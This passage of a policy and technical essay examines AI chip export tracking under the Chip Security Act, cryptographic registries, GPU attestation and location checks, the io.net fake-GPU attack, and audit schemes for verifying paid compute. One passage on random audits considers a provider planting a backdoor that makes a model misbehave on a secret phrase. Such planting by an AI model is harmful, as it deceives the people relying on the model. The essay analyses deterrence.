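The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a remote off-switch or changes to the physical chip. With 30 days' notice to Congress, the department could waive the rules if foreign chips not subject to them put American makers at too great a disadvantage.

These concessions respond to strong opposition from the chip industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) rejected mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could damage trust in American products. Some data centres have no internet connection, so a signal from outside could not reach their chips. The objection is weaker against the June text, which allows inspections and company statements as alternatives. Industry isn't united. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology support the bill, according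 to an NBC News report relayed in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though a tracking requirement could well bring them customers.

Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, so the claim rests on Foster's account. An existing product makes the claim more plausible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which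 country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Even if the tool helps customers find their own chips, it may fail when a customer wants to hide them.

Other critics find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random, so an owner who knew the date could borrow GPUs to fill empty racks. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, also considers the deadlines too long. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the final rule would be due in December 2027. By then, most of the 23.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan forecasts for 2027 would have shipped. Commerce could still ask about the exported chips for its record, but it would be tracing them after they had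 left the country.

As of 9 December 2026, the Act is not yet law. Senator Tim Scott, the last person whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The House published its own version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). All three chip bills are in the House's final version, and The Business Times expects Congress to pass them within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act looks likely to become law, although its final wording may differ from the June amendment.

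### Whether a registry needs a blockchain

An ordinary database at the Commerce Department would satisfy the Chip Security Act, which doesn't call for a blockchain. People who fear that the department might alter its records could use a simpler safeguard than a blockchain, one that already protects most of the web.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate from a company that vouches for the site's identity. In 2011 attackers obtained false certificates for well-known sites. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which certificate issuers record the certificates they issue. The keeper of a log can add entries but cannot remove or change one unnoticed. Major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging, and a website's owner can watch the logs for certificates it never requested.

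The log's entries are combined in a tree of hashes, the short fingerprints that also link the blocks of a blockchain. The keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single fingerprint remains, and signs and publishes that fingerprint. The system needs no token or vote among computers. To prove that one chip is in a log of 40 million, the keeper supplies 26 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data, from which anyone can recalculate the final fingerprint. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

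| Type of record | Tampering | Secrecy | Correcting errors | Distrust between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's database | The regulator can change entries unnoticed | The regulator decides who can read | A clerk changes the entry | Other states have to trust the regulator |
| Permissioned ledger | Requires enough members to collude | Members can usually read the entries | Members agree on a new entry | Each state can have a vote, and perhaps a veto |
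| Public blockchain | Very difficult for any one party | Anyone can read unencrypted entries permanently | Depends on the key holder or on an override | No state controls the record, but strangers maintain it |
| Append-only log | Visible to anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint | The keeper can publish fingerprints only | The keeper adds a new entry | Each state can check the other's log |

Errors are a serious problem for a public blockchain. Suppose a cloud company goes bankrupt and a court awards its 10,000 GPUs to a bank. If only the company's private key can transfer the entries, and its managers have lost the key or refuse to use it, the ledger will list the wrong owner indefinitely. The designers could give the court a key that overrides the owner's, but everyone would then have to trust whoever holds that key, and a public blockchain is supposed to avoid that kind of trust.

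The case for a permissioned ledger is stronger when rival governments keep the record together. Suppose seven governments each run a node and the ledger is designed to work even if two of them cheat. Standard methods then require five approvals for each new entry. If three governments side with Washington, three side with Beijing and one stays neutral, neither camp can rewrite the record, even with the neutral government's help. But either camp can block every new entry by refusing to approve it. This danger is realistic because Beijing has denounced the Chip Security Act and its companion bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

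The United States and China could avoid the deadlock by each keeping its own log and sending the other its latest fingerprint every day. If the United States deleted an entry from March, its log would no longer match the fingerprints China had stored. Both governments would also have to compare fingerprints with neutral observers, because a dishonest government could keep one version of its log for the other government and a different version for everyone else.

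No type of ledger can reveal a chip that nobody entered, and two rival states would worry far more about a secret data centre than about a later change to an honest entry. A blockchain may still be worth having if the registry also holds deposits, because a smart contract could take an owner's deposit when an inspector reports a breach. If the registry only keeps records, an append-only log protects against tampering nearly as well as a blockchain and is much simpler.

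Public logs of web certificates work partly because browsers reject certificates that aren't logged. A chip registry would need a similar way to enforce registration, because otherwise owners would lose nothing by staying out. For example, manufacturers could deny repairs and software updates to unregistered GPUs, or customs services could stop them at the border.

### Public visibility and secret holdings

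A fully public registry would let a start-up see how many GPUs its competitors hold and whether Nvidia favours them. But it would also let rivals estimate the size of a laboratory's next model, thieves look up the address of a valuable cluster, and a hostile state learn which data centres serve the military. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of overseeing compute.

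Even a closed registry carries some of this risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who find a flaw in a location mechanism could obtain location data from chips in government and military systems. Manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a feature added for export may end up in domestic machines too. Inspections and company statements avoid this weakness, but whoever collects the results still holds a list that attackers would have reason to steal.

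Publishing only totals is the simplest compromise. A registrar could release the number of GPUs in each country every quarter, with a delay. This would show the public roughly how compute is distributed while hiding most individual holdings. However, in a country where one company has the only large data centre, the total would reveal roughly how many GPUs that company holds.

A more refined method is to publish commitments. The owner combines an entry with a long random number, hashes the result and publishes only the hash. The random number prevents a competitor from hashing every plausible entry, such as "20,000 H100s in Texas", and looking for a match. If an inspector arrives six months later, the owner reveals the entry and the random number, and the inspector checks them against the published hash, so the owner can't change the original claim to match what the inspector finds.

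Some commitments also allow calculations on hidden numbers. One well-known kind represents a number of chips *n* as *C* = gⁿ × hʳ, where g and h are fixed public numbers and *r* is a secret random number. The calculation uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it practically impossible to work backwards from *C* to *n*. Multiplying several commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the total number of chips.

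Suppose Nvidia sells 500, 300 and 200 GPUs to three customers. It publishes one commitment for each sale, then reveals the total of 1,000 and the sum of the three random numbers, *R*. Anyone can multiply the commitments and check that the product equals g¹⁰⁰⁰ × hᴿ. If TSMC's production count is also 1,000, no chip is missing from the accounts, and the public still doesn't know who bought how many. Each customer can check its own commitment if Nvidia tells it the random number used for that sale.

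A dishonest company could force a wrong total to match by inventing a customer who bought minus 200 chips. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can rule this out. The company uses it to prove that every hidden number lies between zero and, say, one million. Similar proofs could show that no entry names a forbidden country.

These methods protect secrets well, but the proofs cover only what is entered in the registry. If Nvidia and a customer agree to record 500 GPUs when the customer received 300, the totals still match and the other 200 can go elsewhere. An inspector therefore has to see some of the hidden entries and count the machines. Even when the contents are hidden, the number and timing of entries may reveal information, for example when a burst of entries follows a laboratory's announcement of a new data centre.

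With commitments, a start-up also loses much of what it wanted from a public registry. It could confirm that the accounts balance, but it could not tell whether a competitor that ordered later received its chips sooner. An auditor with access to the entries could check this for the start-up, but the start-up would then have to trust the auditor.

### Holding a chip and being entitled to one

A registry records who has each GPU but gives nobody else a claim to it. Suppose a university needs 64 GPUs for six weeks and finds in a complete public registry that one laboratory holds 200,000. The laboratory can still refuse to share them, and Nvidia can still fill every other customer's order first. Sastry and colleagues classify the registry as a tool for visibility and discuss the redistribution of compute separately, as a policy that governments would have to choose.

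A registry could make an allocation rule workable. A government that wanted to cap each company's share of new chips, or to reserve some for universities, would need to know who already holds what. A company could get around the cap by buying through subsidiaries, so the registry would have to record who owns each buyer.

A registry could also help compute marketplaces catch fraud. An owner who lists one GPU under forty names would need forty serial numbers, and a marketplace could reject any that are missing from the registry or already in use. A registry would be less effective against an owner who promises the same GPU for the same hours to researchers on one ledger and paying customers on another. The serial number could legitimately appear on both ledgers for different hours, so the marketplaces would also have to compare bookings.

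The American registry would do little for smaller buyers in the United States. The June text does not direct the Commerce Department to apply its requirements to chips inside the country or to make the record of exported chips public. A start-up waiting for servers could not use that record to find out which buyers were supplied first.

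## Proving that a GPU exists, where it is and how fast it runs

In mid-April 2024, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to the compute marketplace io.net, according to a statement by its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, covered in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. io.net spent several days separating the real machines from the fake ones, which itself caused disruption. Shadid warned that GPU supply might be lower for a while as suppliers rejoined the network.

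The fake GPUs brought in no money at first, but the people who listed them hoped to profit from an airdrop, the crypto industry's term for a giveaway of tokens. io.net was about to issue its own token, and people expected it to give some to those who had supplied machines, with larger shares for accounts that had more GPUs. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, the cheats bought virtual GPUs from people selling them for this purpose, and used leaked user IDs to make non-existent machines appear on the project's public list. A fake GPU cost very little compared with a real H100, which cost tens of thousands of dollars.

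The io.net network had recently listed more than half a million machines. Tests reduced this to 120,000 "verified" ones, but cheats had got past those tests too, and Shadid's final count was about 12,000. Some of the other 108,000 may have been real GPUs that were switched off or unsuitable for joint work, but if the tests passed close to nine bad entries for every good one, they were nearly useless.

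Self-reported inventory failed because the owner controls the reporting software. A marketplace's program gets the name of the installed GPU from the operating system, and an owner can change what the operating system returns. A better check requires something that is hard to produce without the hardware, such as a signature from a key inside the chip or the result of a difficult calculation within a few seconds.

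### Signatures from inside the chip

An inspector can be wrong about what is in a server even after seeing it in person. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen and then querying a running chip for its identity.

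In attestation, the verifier sends the chip a long random number that it has never used before. The chip combines the number with a hash of its firmware and settings, and signs the result with a private key unique to that chip. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, a genuine chip running approved software has just replied. An old reply fails because it contains the wrong random number. The verifier can also detect an owner who lists one GPU under forty names, because all forty replies will carry the same identity.

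On recent data-centre GPUs, Nvidia offers attestation as part of a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area where a program can run without the machine's owner reading or changing it. A renter can check the attestation before sending a confidential model to a stranger's server. However, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that many rented GPUs offer no such check, especially the consumer and workstation cards common on open marketplaces. The renter also has to trust Nvidia's signing keys. An owner with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key or break into the protected area, and Nvidia does not design its system to withstand advanced physical attacks.

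Any machine can use a copied key, so Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to recognise a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the GPU's processing blocks race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and a new random seed changes the race each time, so an owner can't replay an old result. In tests on 24 rented H200s, with 480 runs in total, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

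That is a good result for 24 GPUs, but a registry would have to distinguish millions. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes. Someone also has to record each chip's fingerprints before it is sold, so the method won't work for chips already in use unless their owners cooperate.

A renter can use a simpler fingerprint to check whether the provider has swapped the machine during a lease. Alpay and Alpay time how long each processing block takes to reach different parts of the memory. On one consumer GPU under full load for six hours, these times typically varied by only 0.09 of a clock cycle. The test also distinguished two GPUs perfectly, but they were different models. Tee and Happel's experiment is better evidence that one can tell apart two chips of the same model.

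### Puzzles against the clock

A timed test does not need a key. The verifier sends a fresh puzzle, the GPU solves it, and the verifier checks both the answer and the time it took. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, designed four such tests for cases in which neither the GPU nor the computer around it is trustworthy:

- a search for a number whose hash falls below a target, which keeps thousands of parallel threads busy
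- a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so that extra processors cannot shorten it
- a multiplication of very large matrices, the operation on which AI models spend most of their time
- a memory test, which shows whether a large block of data is really stored on the GPU

The hash search is the least precise of these, because finding the number is partly luck. On an older Nvidia T4, solving times followed an exponential distribution, in which about one attempt in twenty takes more than three times the average. The verifier therefore needs many rounds before it can judge a machine. The chain of calculations gave much steadier times. Times for the matrix test, which ran on an H100, also varied with luck, but the test used the parts of the chip that matter most for AI.

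For the memory test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data that the owner cannot compress. At an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes, it sends fresh random numbers, which the GPU must combine with values from scattered places in that data. If the owner has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory, every access crosses a slower connection. Over 550 tests, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is long enough to detect over a network.

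This would have stopped much of the io.net fraud. A virtual GPU has no fast memory, and a gaming card with 24 GB cannot hold the block. An H100 has 80 GB, so it can hold one block but not forty. An owner with one real GPU can answer for only one of forty listings on time if the verifier challenges them all at once, but may be able to answer for several if it challenges them one after another.

The memory test uses hardly any power but leaves a renter only 20 GB on an 80 GB card. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion parameters alongside it, the model pushed part of the test's block of data out of the GPU's memory and the answers came late. Such delays could help a regulator detect secret AI work, but a marketplace would have to run the test between rentals. The other three tests compete with the customer's job for processing power and take longer when a large model is running,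 so a late answer doesn't show whether the GPU is fake, weaker than advertised or busy.

Monfared and colleagues do not set time limits or estimate error rates. A marketplace would have to choose its own time limit, and tightening it to exclude more cheats would also reject more honest owners. An owner can also pass a puzzle to another GPU of the same model elsewhere. Small rounding differences identify the model that did the calculation, but not the individual chip.

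io.net now tests its suppliers in both ways. According to its help page *Block Rewards Nomination Eligibility Status*, a machine qualifies for rewards only if it has solved a puzzle within the current hour, and it may fail the memory test no more than three times in a calendar month. The company also repeats the puzzle when a reward period is about to close, according to *Block Rewards*. These tests show that some suitable GPU was available at that time, but whether it then does a customer's job correctly requires a separate check.

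Renters can also use timing to check whether they have the GPU model they paid for. Nvidia's B200 is made of two joined pieces of silicon. Alpay and Alpay found that its 148 active processing blocks fell into two groups of 74, and that reaching memory on the other side took 30 clock cycles longer. The H200 also showed two groups, with a different number of blocks, while the older V100 showed no division. A provider that bills for a B200 but supplies a V100 would have to imitate this timing pattern as well as change the reported model name.

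### Location from signal delay

No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. If a server at a known place sends a challenge and receives the chip's answer *t* seconds later, the chip can be no farther away than

distance = 300,000 km/s × *t* / 2.

Dividing by two accounts for the return journey. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, a signal can cover at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because a cheat could use a microwave link, which carries signals at nearly the full speed of light. Any time the chip spends signing lengthens the round trip, which can only make the circle larger.

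A short delay is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, but a long delay proves very little about its location, because an owner can add delay but cannot reduce the time the signal needs to travel. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. An answer within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. An answer after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 km, so it could be in China, or in Malaysia on a slow connection. A regulator therefore has to place servers close to the approved sites and treat a failure to answer quickly as a reason to investigate.

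Several servers narrow the area, since the chip has to lie inside all their circles. Alpay and Alpay tried this with rented GPUs. For a machine advertised in Sofia, measurements to 30 landmarks narrowed the location to a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. This excluded nine of eleven false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. For a B200, they used 168 measuring points around the world, the nearest of which got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds. This placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and excluded all eleven false locations. They discarded one more measuring point whose result was physically impossible, probably because its registered address was wrong, so the locations of measuring points need checking too.

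The calculation uses the speed of light in fibre. Using the speed of light in a vacuum would increase the radius of the closest circle from 79 km to about 118 km, which is still small enough to identify a country in most cases.

A chip could be in Shenzhen while a decoy in Malaysia replies in its place, so the reply has to contain the chip's signature or fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay combine their delay measurements with the GPU's memory timings in one certificate. But the measuring points in the B200 test timed replies from a network port on the host computer, not from the GPU itself, so a cheat might still get away with putting a decoy in the right city. A challenge that the chip has to sign is more convincing, as long as the chip's key is safe.

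Fingerprinting is slow, which makes it harder for the verifier to measure distance as well. Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds, so a cheater who makes it run 1% faster saves 29 milliseconds. The chip could then be more than 4,000 km farther away and answer no later. Signing a message with a key takes far less time, so speeding it up would hide much less distance.

Researchers disagree about how soon signed location checks could be ready. Scher and Thiergart consider them highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and expect them to take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald say they could work within about one year, and put the cost at less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell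 chips. The shorter estimate now looks more realistic for a basic system, but not for one that can withstand a government's attempts to deceive it.

Location checks can also preserve some of an owner's privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a secure chip measure its distance from a landmark and report only that it is in a permitted area. Both the owner and the regulator would have to trust the hardware.

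Delay tests don't work on a chip that is still packed for shipping, so smugglers can divert it between the factory and the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking serial numbers at random from a registry and asking the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, so that inspectors don't have to travel to data centres. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs, so removing one occasionally would not disrupt them much. Staff there would still have to check that the chip is not a copy bearing the right serial number.

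### Paying owners to tell the truth

A marketplace with 10,000 listed GPUs could test them all every hour, but the tests would waste a lot of processing time. In *Capacity oracles*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, maryam and mike (2026) ask whether the marketplace could instead pay suppliers in a way that gets them to report their capacity truthfully. A customer with a large job needs these reports because a network's completed jobs don't show how much more it could do.

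In their model, each supplier reports a capacity *b*, and a unit of work costs every supplier $1. The rule has two parts:

- With a small probability *ε*, the network gives the supplier work equal to its full reported capacity. Otherwise it gives none.
- If the supplier completes all the work, it receives *b* + *r*(*b*), its costs plus a reward that rises with *b*. If it completes less, it receives nothing.

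Suppose a supplier has 64 GPUs and the audit probability is 2%. If it reports 50, it can pass an audit but gets a smaller reward than if it had reported 64. If it reports 80, it fails every audit. Reporting 64 is best whatever the other suppliers do, and the expected reward is 2% of *r*(64). In theory, the network can make audits very rare and still learn the true capacity at almost no cost.

This works only if each supplier has one identity. The owner of the 64 GPUs could register a hundred times and report the same GPUs each time. The chance that the network audits at least one of these identities is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The owner uses the real GPUs to pass one audit and ignores the rest, since failing carries no penalty. The owner's expected reward rises more than fortyfold, and the network counts 6,400 GPUs instead of 64.

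One fix is to correlate the payments by auditing either everyone or no one, and paying only if every supplier completes its work. An owner who has falsely reported 6,400 GPUs then has to run all of them at once and fails, so false identities no longer help. But one malicious supplier can deprive everyone else of payment by refusing to work, and ordinary faults would have much the same effect. If 100 honest suppliers each complete an audit 99% of the time, independently of one another, all of them succeed only 37% of the time.

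The other repair is slashing, which takes the deposit of any identity that fails an audit. This stops an owner who registers the same 64 GPUs a hundred times, but not one who poses as many small suppliers. If the reward is a fixed amount per GPU, the owner can invent 1,280 suppliers with one GPU each. The network will audit about 26 of them at a time and almost never more than 64, so the 64 real GPUs can nearly always do the work. The owner collects twenty times the honest reward and hardly ever loses a deposit. maryam and mike show that, with fixed rewards per GPU, some version of this trick is profitable however large the deposit is, as long as the cheat can afford enough deposits.

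This last condition matters in practice. According to *$IO Staking*, io.net requires a stake of 200 of its tokens per GPU, multiplied by a factor that depends on the GPU model, or 16,000 tokens for eight H100s. At that rate, a supplier claiming 1,280 imaginary H100s would have to stake 2.56 million tokens. A minimum size for each supplier would also help, because the trick depends on small pieces.

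The post's own solution is to make the reward rise faster than capacity. If it rises with the square of capacity, one supplier with 64 GPUs earns twice as much as two suppliers with 32 each combined. Splitting may still be profitable if audits are too rare. In one example, the best strategy at an audit rate of 1.7% was to pose as 44 suppliers, each with a fifth of the real capacity, while at 3.4% it was to report honestly. With squared rewards and a deposit of eight times the cost of running a supplier's full capacity once, maryam and mike calculate that reliable reports would cost the network about 20% of what it would pay to keep every machine busy. Customers' jobs can replace some of the artificial work and lower this cost. However, squared rewards favour large suppliers, which is a drawback for a network meant to be open to small ones.

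The model also assumes that checking the work is free, that all suppliers have the same known costs and that capacity doesn't change. In a reply to the post, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described owners who would lend their GPUs only when they didn't need them for their own AI work. Such an owner could truthfully report 64 GPUs at noon and have 20 to spare an hour later. The model deals with only one kind of resource, whereas a marketplace has to add up H100s, gaming cards and chips from other makers.

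### From the data sheet to the delivered hour

Li and colleagues try to create a common unit for such different machines, the D-PIN SCU. They compare a chip with an H100 in five respects and take a weighted average: calculating speed (35%), memory bandwidth (25%), memory size (20%), the speed of connections to other chips (15%) and energy efficiency (5%). An H100 scores exactly 1. This gives the nominal capacity, which they then correct for losses:

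deliverable capacity = nominal capacity × connections × heat × faults × (1 − share already in use).

Eight H100s have a nominal capacity of 8 units. Even with the best connections, the correction for joint work is 0.95, which leaves 7.6. If the chips overheat and slow to 90% of normal speed, and one of the eight fails, 6.0 units remain. If another customer is using a quarter of the machine, a new renter can get only 4.5. For chips loosely connected over the public internet, the correction for joint work starts at 0.5.

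The same machine can also lose more speed on one job than on another. Li and colleagues found that a server with eight H100s reached only 40% of its theoretical speed when exchanging one-megabyte messages, compared with 93% for two-gigabyte messages. One number per machine is therefore useful for accounts and rough planning, but a renter with an unusual job still needs to test that job on the machine. Alibaba's records of 155,410 GPUs, which Li and colleagues cite, also show that some GPUs stood idle because their servers had no ordinary processors to spare, or because the GPUs were in the wrong parts of the network to work together.

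The unit's calibration is less convincing than its design. The published ratings put AMD's MI300X well below what its data sheet implies and Huawei's Ascend 910B well above. Li and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that data sheets cannot predict real performance. They may be right, but the ratings come from internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat, so the gaps could also reflect the company's choice of tests. The five weights are initial estimates, because Li and colleagues have not yet run their method for fitting them to measurements.

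The validation covered one site in Shanghai, with ten servers of eight GPUs each. The site's capacity was 59.5 units. Over 720 hours at an average utilisation of 78%, this gives about 33,400 unit-hours, close to the roughly 33,000 that the company billed. The match shows that the company did not bill for more than its machines could have delivered by its own ratings, but not that the ratings were correct, since both numbers depend on them. Three servers had no internal test results and were rated from data sheets. As a result, a server with AMD's MI308X scored 8.5 and one with the closely related MI300X only 6.8, although the data sheets put the MI300X well ahead.

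To catch false claims, the system sets each machine a short calculation every five minutes, a longer one every hour and a small training task every day. Li and colleagues estimate that all their checks together use less than 0.5% of capacity. How often machines need to be checked depends on the penalty. In an illustrative calculation for the Shanghai site, an owner overstates capacity by 20% and a check catches this nine times out of ten. If the penalty is permanent exclusion, which loses the owner a year's revenue, a 0.06% chance of a check each day is enough to make the lie unprofitable, provided the owner can't rejoin under another name. If the owner would lose only a small deposit, the daily chance has to be between 5% and 50%.

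### Owners, users and undeclared machines

None of these tests identifies the owner. A GPU can sign a challenge, solve a puzzle and answer from the right city whether it belongs to the company named on the ledger, a bank that has seized it or a thief. Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to search company filings for links between a buyer and firms under restrictions. These searches can expose a shell company before a sale, but they don't monitor what happens afterwards.

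The chip's user is harder still to identify. A GPU in Malaysia returns the same results whether its renter is a local university or an intermediary for a Chinese company. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate this as only moderately effective, and auditors would need records that cloud companies would prefer to keep private.

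An owner can also leave some machines undeclared. Every test described here starts with a challenge to a machine the verifier already knows about, and a random request for a chip can only pick serial numbers in the registry. International nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq in the late 1980s, when they focused on individual facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. They later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, this could include electricity use and infrared images that show the heat of an undeclared data centre, both of which Ansari discusses. A capacity oracle gives owners a reason to declare every GPU, but only if the reward is worth more to them than secrecy.

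## Proving that the paid-for work was done

A provider's GPU can pass every test of identity, location and speed, and the provider can still cheat on the job. Suppose a university pays a stranger on a compute marketplace to train a model for three weeks. It gets back a file of several billion numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the provider ran every training step or stopped after two weeks. The model may perform worse than the researchers hoped, but that wouldn't prove cheating, because honest training runs often disappoint too. A provider selling answers from a large model can also run a smaller one and keep the money it saves. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that researchers have already documented false claims about models in paid services.

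Checking a Bitcoin miner's work takes a single hash, however long the miner searched for the answer. For most AI work, checking a model's answer takes about as much computation as producing it again.

### Running the job twice

The simplest check is to give the same job to two providers and compare the results. If one run costs $1,000, the renter pays $2,000. A mismatch shows that at least one result is wrong, but not which one. A third run, for another $1,000, can settle this by majority as long as most of the providers are honest, but on an open marketplace one person may control all three.

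Matching results can mislead as well, because one provider may have copied the other's. The marketplace can prevent copying by making each provider publish a commitment to its result before any provider reveals its own. This does not stop two providers who agreed in advance on a false result.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes an older method, proof of learning, that tries to reduce how much of the work the verifier must repeat. The provider saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and the verifier reruns the stretches of training in which the model changed most. The method assumes that honest training mostly changes a model in small steps. Other researchers have since found practical ways to fool it, and Arun and colleagues consider it suitable for low-value jobs at most.

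### Random audits and deposits

A marketplace can instead repeat a few jobs, chosen at random after delivery, and take a deposit from any provider whose result turns out to be false. Let *g* be the gain from cheating on one job, *S* the collateral and *p* the probability of an audit. If an audited cheat loses the collateral and doesn't keep the gain, cheating fails to pay on average when

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *g*, or equivalently *p* > *g* / (*S* + *g*).

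For a gain of $2 and collateral of $100, *p* has to exceed 2/102, or about 2%. The marketplace then repeats about two jobs in every hundred, which adds about 2% to the computing cost, compared with 100% for repeating every job. If the cheat keeps the $2 even when caught, the simpler slashing rule *p* × *S* > *g* applies and the threshold is exactly 2%. The difference matters more when collateral is small. With collateral of only $2, the marketplace would have to audit more than half of all jobs if a caught cheat forfeits the gain. If the cheat keeps it, even auditing every job would only make cheating break even.

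The $100 also has to cover all the jobs a provider has open. A provider that cheats on 100 of them at once gains nearly $200. Auditing 2% of jobs has an 87% chance of catching at least one of the 100, but the provider then loses only $100.

Besides cheating to save computing, a provider could hide a backdoor in the model that makes it misbehave when given a secret phrase. If somebody pays the provider $5,000 to do this, the same $100 deposit deters it only at an audit rate above 98%. Random audits therefore work much better against providers who skip work than against those paid to sabotage it.

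Lin and Zhang let the collateral grow with the number of jobs by using a worker's own unpaid earnings as the deposit. Their proposed Open Inference Market would hold each payment for a week. A worker who does 2,000 jobs a day would then have about 14,000 payments at stake and lose them all if an audit exposed one false answer. In their model the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, and cheating doesn't pay if

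*p* × *d* × (*B* + *E*) ≥ *g*,

where *d* is the chance that an audit recognises a false answer, *E* is the worker's pending earnings and *B* is any separate deposit.

Lin and Zhang cautiously assume that a worker gains as much from cheating as the whole payment for the job, and set *d* at 90%. With no separate deposit, the market has to audit at least 1 / (0.9 × 14,000) of this worker's jobs, or one in 12,600. They double this rate for safety, which gives 0.32 repeated jobs a day, or about one every three days. A worker with 200 jobs a day has a tenth as much at stake and must be audited at ten times the rate, which again comes to 0.32 repeated jobs a day. The total number of repeated jobs therefore depends on how many workers there are, not on how busy they are.

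A new worker has no earnings to lose, so the market always audits the first job and audits later ones less and less often. At 2,000 jobs a day, the market repeats about 21 of a newcomer's jobs before the collateral reaches its full size. The separate deposit for the first job is about a ninth of one payment, so someone with one GPU and little money could join more easily than they could join io.net, which requires suppliers to stake tokens first. A cheat who returns under a new name has to start again with no collateral and frequent audits.

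However, the result depends on quick verdicts. Lin and Zhang require only that a verdict arrive before the market releases the payment for that job. If the verdict takes almost the full week, a worker could cheat on every job in the meantime. On their assumptions, the worker would gain a week's earnings and face an 86% chance of losing the same amount, so cheating would still be slightly profitable on average.

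The auditing also has to be checked. In Lin and Zhang's design, a public random number determines which jobs to audit, and it appears only after the worker's receipt is in an append-only log. Anyone can repeat the selection, so the operator can't secretly exempt a favored worker. But an auditor who rarely finds a false answer can save money by approving every answer without rerunning the job. The market could catch such auditors by occasionally giving them answers already known to be wrong.

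Audits can also harm honest workers by wrongly rejecting their answers. Suppose workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income this way. Lin and Zhang calculate that if audits catch 90% of false answers, they can wrongly reject at most 0.9% of honest ones. If audits wrongly reject 1%, any audit rate high enough to deter cheating costs honest workers more than they will accept. Holding payments for longer doesn't help, because it increases the loss from a wrongful rejection as much as it increases deterrence.

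### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

When two providers run the same job and get different results, someone has to find out which provider is wrong. Verde, a procedure that Arun and colleagues developed at the company Gensyn, lets a referee with little computing power do this. If the providers start with the same model and data but finish with different models, their calculations must first diverge at a particular operation. The referee finds that operation and repeats only that one.

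A training run of 8,000 steps could go as follows:

1. Each provider saves a checkpoint every 400 steps, 20 in all, and sends the referee a hash of the finished model. If the two hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. If they differ, each provider sends the hashes of its 20 checkpoints. Suppose these agree at step 3,200 and differ at step 3,600.
3. Both providers rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every twentieth step. They then rerun the 20 steps in which the new hashes diverge and send a hash for each, which identifies the first disputed step.
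4. A training step consists of many operations in a fixed order. The providers rerun the disputed step and send a hash for each operation, covering its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first one that differs.
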